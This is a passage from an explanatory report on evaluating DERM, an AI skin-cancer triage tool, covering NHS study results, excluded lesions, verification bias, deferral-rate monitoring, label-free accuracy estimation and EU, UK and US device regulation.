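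*Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, a 2024 white paper by the consultancy Edge Health, compares DERM with dermatologists on ruling out melanoma. Stanciuc reports that 99.8% of the lesions cleared by DERM were not melanoma, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists. That is 2 and 11 missed melanomas per 1,000 cleared lesions. But the dermatologists' figure was pooled from other studies, so the two figures are not based on the same lesions.

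In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, a version certified in the EU for use with an ordinary smartphone and no dermatoscope. The NHS results above are weak evidence of how well DERM Zero works, because they come from dermoscopic images and a change of image type is one of the largest possible shifts in a classifier's input.

### Lesions that DERM cannot assess

About a quarter of urgent referrals never reach DERM. NICE found that studies excluded between 15.6% and 27.4% of lesions because of their characteristics, and the share was about 25% in the company's NHS data. In *Response*, DERM researchers Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024) break down the 3,575 exclusions at two NHS trusts, in Birmingham and West Suffolk.

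| Reason | Lesions |
|---|---|
| Too large for the dermatoscope | 786 |
| Open or ulcerated | 693 |
| Hair, tattoos or scars | 588 |
| Network or image quality problems | 498 |
| Nails, mucosa, palms or soles | 435 |
| Several reasons | 403 |
| Other | 172 |

These lesions go straight to a dermatologist. At Earnshaw and colleagues' hospital, DERM could not analyse another 208 of the 1,230 images (17%) that had passed the eligibility check.

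The deferral rate should include cases that the eligibility rules exclude before the classifier assesses them. In Birmingham, the later of two DERM versions marked 41% of its assessed cases for discharge, which was 31% of all cases. The other 69% still needed a dermatologist, not counting any checks of the discharges.

### Objections from dermatologists

Thomas and colleagues, some of whom work for Skin Analytics, studied 14,500 cases from 2021 and 2022. Dermatologists working with the company checked every discharge that DERM proposed and overturned 36% to 49% of them, depending on the hospital and version. Twelve skin cancers emerged among the 1,561 discharges proposed by the first version, and none among the 1,783 proposed by the second. The researchers concluded that hospitals could safely drop the second read for low-risk lesions.

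In a commentary on the study, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) raise three objections. First, DERM did not assess 24.7% of the cases, and the paper did not break down the reasons. Second, many diagnoses were still pending. The recorded share of cases with skin cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk between the two versions, which suggests many cancers were missing from the later data. Third, the specificity figures left out atypical naevi, and in Birmingham the second version classified only 40.4% of these as non-malignant.

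The DERM researchers reply that the exclusions follow the device's licensed use and are not selection bias. They attribute the falling cancer rate to delays in surgery and pathology. They concede that attrition bias may affect the accuracy figures and that longer follow-up may reveal more missed cancers. But they point out that sensitivity was also high in the first period, which the delays did not affect.

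The reply on exclusions is reasonable for judging the device, but a hospital planning its staffing still has to count the excluded lesions. The second objection is stronger, because the case for dropping the second read depends heavily on finding no cancers in 1,783. Most of the missing cancers were probably in lesions that DERM had already referred, so they would not count against it. At the first version's rate, however, about 14 cancers would have appeared among the second version's proposed discharges. The second version may have been better, or some cancers may still have been awaiting a biopsy.

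Earnshaw and colleagues' results also support the objection. At their hospital, remote reviewers looked at 311 lesions that DERM had been able to assess and sent 80 for an appointment. Four lesions that DERM had called benign turned out to be cancers, one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas. If DERM proposed all 311 for discharge, those four are 1.3% of the total (95% interval 0.5% to 3.3%). DERM labelled three more cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratosis. Those patients did see a dermatologist, but a hospital that gave actinic keratoses low priority could have delayed their diagnosis.

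Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature, but the value of that review depends partly on its cost. NICE's external reviewers estimated that if DERM's sensitivity is 95%, a second read could raise it to about 98%. If a trust receives 10,000 urgent referrals, 6% of them are cancers, and DERM can assess three quarters of both the cancers and the other cases, the second read would find 13 or 14 extra cancers. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that a second read at such a trust would cost about £60,000 and use 900 appointments. That is roughly £4,400 and 67 appointments for each extra cancer. Anderson and colleagues calculate that 12.6% of cases at the two trusts were skin cancers. At that rate, the cost per extra cancer would be about half as high.

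In *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK's most common cancer* (2025), the chair of the British Association of Dermatologists' AI working party writes that the association is keen to see whether AI tools can safely reduce the number of referrals.

### Cancers hidden among accepted lesions

All these figures are subject to verification bias, which arises when a test's result influences who gets the definitive diagnosis. Doctors biopsy suspicious lesions but rarely those that a gate has accepted as benign, so the gate's misses tend to go undetected.

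In the running example, the classifier recognises 8 of the 16 accepted melanomas and calls the other 8 benign. If the clinic biopsies only the lesions that the classifier calls melanoma, it finds 8 melanomas and no misses, so it records a sensitivity of 100% among accepted cases when the true figure is 50%. If two of the 8 patients with missed melanomas return with a growing lesion and the clinic links them to their first visit, the recorded sensitivity falls to 80%, still far above the true figure.

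Verification bias can also make specificity look worse than it is. Earnshaw and colleagues' specificity of 21% comes from lesions that a dermatologist had chosen to biopsy, so it leaves out most of the harmless lesions that DERM had correctly cleared.

Thomas and colleagues used biopsies to confirm cancers but accepted a dermatologist's opinion for benign lesions. They argue that biopsying every patient would be unethical. In their reply to Anderson and colleagues, they cite a sensitivity of 94.9% for teledermatology, so dermatologists reading photographs may themselves call about one cancer in 20 benign.

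A clinic can reduce the bias without biopsying everyone by auditing a random sample of accepted lesions. A dermatologist reads each lesion without knowing whether the gate accepted it, ideally with deferred lesions mixed in so that the reader can't guess. A second photograph some months later can reveal growth that wasn't apparent at the first reading.

A small audit gives only a rough estimate, as the earlier sample of 200 accepted lesions showed. The clinic can audit some groups more heavily, such as lesions just above the threshold, if it weights each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. It should still sample the classifier's most confident answers, because the worst silent failures are among them.

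Follow-up catches some errors that the audit misses. Thomas and colleagues searched for patients who returned with the same lesion and counted cancers found within six months as misses. They found none among lesions that the two DERM versions had assessed and the service had discharged. But a patient with a slow-growing basal cell carcinoma may not return within six months, and some patients go to another hospital. NICE suggests using data from the national cancer registry, which could also identify those patients.

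### Collecting 59 verified cases

A clinic that wants to show 95% sensitivity for one cancer needs at least 59 verified cases without a miss. If it sees N lesions a year, a share π of them have the cancer and it verifies a share v of those, the wait in years is

T = 59 / (N · π · v).

At 5,000 lesions a year, with the cancer present in one lesion in 1,000 and 80% of cases verified, the wait is nearly 15 years.

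Thomas and colleagues' data give more realistic figures. In about 16 months, Birmingham recorded 198 melanomas with a final diagnosis and West Suffolk 51. At those rates, Birmingham would reach 59 melanomas in about five months and West Suffolk in about a year and a half. The two trusts together recorded only 19 rare skin cancers, a group that includes sarcomas and lymphomas, so they would need about four years to reach 59 for the whole group and much longer for any single cancer in it.

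Even then, the 59 might not count as error-free. DERM's first version classified 3 of its 16 rare cancers as benign. Two of these were melanoma deposits beneath normal-looking skin, and reviewers later judged them unsuitable for the service.

A single clinic therefore cannot verify the gate on rare cancers before letting it act alone. Pooling cases across hospitals would help if the hospitals used the same software version and thresholds and also reported their results separately. For the rarest cancers, the clinic may have to rely on eligibility rules and follow-up instead.

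### Monitoring deferral rates

A clinic should check the deferral rate every week, separately for each site, camera and skin type, because an average can hide large differences. DERM's second version marked for discharge 41% of the cases it assessed in Birmingham but only 25% in West Suffolk. A difference like this may come from the patients, the photographs or the software, and the clinic would need to investigate further to find the cause.

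The clinic can set an alarm for changes in the deferral rate by comparing the number of deferrals in a block of recent cases with the number it expects. If the gate normally defers 20% of cases, a block of 200 should contain about 40 deferrals, and 54 or more would occur by chance about 1% of the time. With the alarm set at 54, a rise to 30% triggers it in about 84% of blocks, but a rise to 25% triggers it in only about 28%. If the clinic monitors ten groups, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, roughly one round of checks in ten will produce at least one.

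Bar-Shalom and colleagues apply their lower bound on the acceptance rate at several thresholds, and raise an alarm if the acceptance rates for recent images fall far enough below the bounds. Using many thresholds can reveal a change in the scores that leaves the acceptance rate at the clinic's own threshold almost unchanged. But lower bounds don't detect a rise in the acceptance rate, which can happen if a camera makes the classifier more confident, so a clinic needs a lower limit on deferrals as well as an upper one.

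Monitoring by skin type is slow and often incomplete. Skin Analytics estimates that 2–4% of patients get an automatic second read because they have one of the two darkest skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. If the same share applied to lesions, a clinic that sees 5,000 lesions a year would see 100 to 200 from these patients and take one to two years to fill a block of 200. In Thomas and colleagues' data, Birmingham did not record skin type for 63% of lesions with the first version and 35% with the second.

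Evidence for darker skin is correspondingly limited. NICE reports that DERM missed no cancers in the company's recent data on these patients, but it wants a second read for them until there is more evidence. Thomas and colleagues had final diagnoses for 94 lesions on the two darkest skin types, including one basal cell carcinoma and one early squamous cell cancer. DERM correctly cleared only 39 of the 88 benign lesions. DERM also excludes nails, palms and soles, where patients with darker skin are most likely to develop melanoma.

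The deferral rate can stay the same while the number of errors rises, as the earlier threshold example showed, and the extra errors may all be missed melanomas. Suppose the clinic in the running example buys a camera that makes some naevi look unusual and some melanomas look harmless. Each column describes 1,000 lesions, 40 of them melanomas.

| | Old camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Benign lesions deferred | 176 | 190 |
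| Melanomas deferred | 24 | 10 |
| Deferral rate | 20% | 20% |
| Accepted lesions called melanoma | 16 | 18 |
| Accepted melanomas called benign | 8 | 20 |
| Share of deferred lesions that are melanomas | 12% | 5% |

The number of missed melanomas among accepted lesions rises from 8 to 20, while the deferral rate stays the same and the number of melanoma calls barely changes. The last row provides a warning without extra work, because clinicians diagnose the deferred lesions anyway. The drop from 12% to 5% could also mean that fewer patients have melanoma, so it is a reason to audit more accepted lesions but does not prove that the gate has failed.

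### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

Some methods estimate accuracy from the classifier's probabilities. The simplest uses the average confidence as the estimate, so an average of 94% across 1,000 new images gives an estimated accuracy of 94%. Neural networks are often overconfident, so these methods first adjust the probabilities until the estimate matches the measured accuracy on older, labelled images.

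Li and colleagues found that a single adjustment for all diagnoses is not enough. It can make the overall estimate right while leaving confidence too high for common classes and too low for rare ones. Suppose, after such an adjustment, a classifier calls 900 of 1,000 labelled lesions benign with 97% average confidence and 96% accuracy. It calls the other 100 melanoma with 61% average confidence and 70% accuracy. The errors cancel out, so average confidence and accuracy across all 1,000 lesions are both 93.4%.

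The classifier's confidence errors for melanoma and for other answers no longer cancel at a referral clinic where it calls 300 of 1,000 lesions melanoma. If accuracy for each answer stays the same, overall accuracy is 88.2%, but average confidence is 86.2%. For the melanoma answers alone, average confidence is nine points too low.

Li and colleagues' tool, MOVAL, uses a separate adjustment for each class and combines several confidence scores, including entropy and energy. It can also estimate other measures, such as sensitivity. They tested it on six image classification and segmentation tasks with 6,572 test settings, and report that it cut estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods in real-world classification tasks.

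However, MOVAL learns its adjustments from the original clinic's images. Li and colleagues mainly consider shifts caused by how images are taken, so their results offer less reassurance about new diseases. Estimates based on confidence also undercount confident errors. If the classifier labels the 20 melanomas that the gate misses with the new camera "benign" with an average confidence of 95%, the estimate will include only one error among them. A falling estimate is a good reason to pause the gate, but auditing is still needed when the estimate is steady.

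### Rules in the EU, the UK and the US

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis is in class IIa or higher. It is in class III, the highest class, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent certification body must approve a class III device, and the manufacturer must update its safety report at least once a year. DERM has a CE mark, the EU's certification label, as a class III device.

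The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment in force since 27 July postpones these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

DERM received a class IIa certificate under UK rules in 2022, and Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required manufacturers to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents. NICE's conditions do not have the same legal force. Skin Analytics describes them, including the second read for patients with black or brown skin, as guidance that hospitals can consider locally.

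In the US, software that analyses skin images to detect cancer is a medical device and needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In January 2024, the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that measures how a lesion scatters light. In its main study, the device detected about 96% of skin cancers, with a specificity of about 21%. Doctors who are not dermatologists can use it to help decide whether to refer a suspicious lesion, but not as the only basis for a diagnosis.

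Under guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA also lets manufacturers seek advance approval for planned changes to AI software, such as retraining. They can then make the approved changes without a new application. A clinic should therefore ask for notice of every update, so that it can run the new version silently before relying on it.
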